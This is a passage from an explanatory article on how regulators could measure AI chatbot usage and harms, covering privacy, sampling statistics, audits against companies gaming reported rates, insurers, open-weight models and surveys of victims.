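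Some companies would first have to collect facts about their users that they don't have, such as ethnicity. The July 2026 amendments help by letting more AI companies process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. It isn't clear whether that permission extends to routine statistics for a regulator. Asking a sample of volunteers would often be less intrusive than collecting everyone's ethnicity, but the volunteers would have to resemble other users.

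Counting harms raises harder privacy questions than measuring usage, because a person or a program has to examine conversations to find the harms. A company that already scans conversations for abuse could build on that system, but people who confide in a chatbot may still object to a pharmacist or psychologist reading what they wrote.

### Cost and gaming

A company that runs its own chatbot can count conversations at very little cost. Hospitals and employers would have to change their record systems, which could be expensive. Small companies would find the paperwork harder than large ones would.

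Sampling greatly reduces the cost of collecting usage data. Suppose researchers check a random 10,000 hospital admissions and find that AI informed a decision in 3,000. The 95% interval for the true share is about 29% to 31%, which is more than precise enough for a denominator. The interval would be wider if the admissions came from only a few hospitals. Because exposure is common, a small sample measures it well, but a sample of the same size would probably contain none of the rare harms. Regulators could therefore use samples to measure exposure while still requiring reports of every serious harm.

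Gaming is the objection I find most troubling, because any published rate gives companies a reason to improve the number instead of the product. They can inflate the usage count with trivial uses, or keep the incident count down by not looking for harms.

Audits can catch the first trick. If an auditor reads 1,000 randomly chosen conversations from B's total of 500 million and finds that about 800 are requests to set a timer, the relevant exposure is roughly 100 million conversations. The auditor can catch the second only by testing the search, for example with planted cases. If two companies each report 50 harms, but one search detects 80% of cases and the other 10%, the estimated totals are about 63 and 500.

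Insurers could also press companies to measure usage and harm. According to Santoro, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators to let them limit their exposure to AI claims. Santoro expects such pressure to reward companies that can demonstrate measurable safety. It would if insurers required companies to share their usage and harm data in return for cover. If insurers exclude AI from their policies, they have no reason to ask for the data, though a company that wants cover back might offer it.

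### Open-weight models and surveys

Some use of open-weight models is never logged, so neither audits nor confidential filing can supply data on it. Part of these models' use can still be measured, because many businesses run them on rented servers or offer them to customers, and those businesses can count requests.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys alongside data from AI companies for harms that are very common or too private for people to report. Surveys can measure exposure regardless of which company made the model. A December 2025 survey they cite found that 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information, twice the share of a year earlier. Of these adults, about 72% had used ChatGPT, 47% Gemini and 15% a product from a health-care provider. These figures are a better basis than web traffic for dividing exposure between companies, because they measure use for health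 information specifically.

Survey answers depend heavily on the question and the sample. Another survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite, from October 2025, found that 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 used AI tools at least once a week for mental health support. Surprisingly, this is higher than the share of all adults who had used a chatbot for any health information. Younger adults use AI more, but some of the gap may come from how each survey defined "support" and "health information", or from who agreed to answer. Asking the same question every year would at least measure the trend in use more reliably than the level.

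Surveys can also count victims, if there are enough of them. A survey of 10,000 randomly chosen adults would find about 100 victims of a scam that affected 1 in 100 people, with a 95% interval of roughly 81 to 122. For a harm that affected 1 in 1,000, it would find about 10, with an interval of 5 to 18, which is still useful. A harm that affected 1 in a million would almost certainly not appear.

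For deepfake fraud, a yearly survey could ask people whether they had received a call or video they believed was fake, and whether they had lost money. The answers would give both the number of victims and a denominator, the number of people scammers had targeted. Some people would misjudge whether AI was involved, but the survey would also include failed attempts, which no software developer could count.
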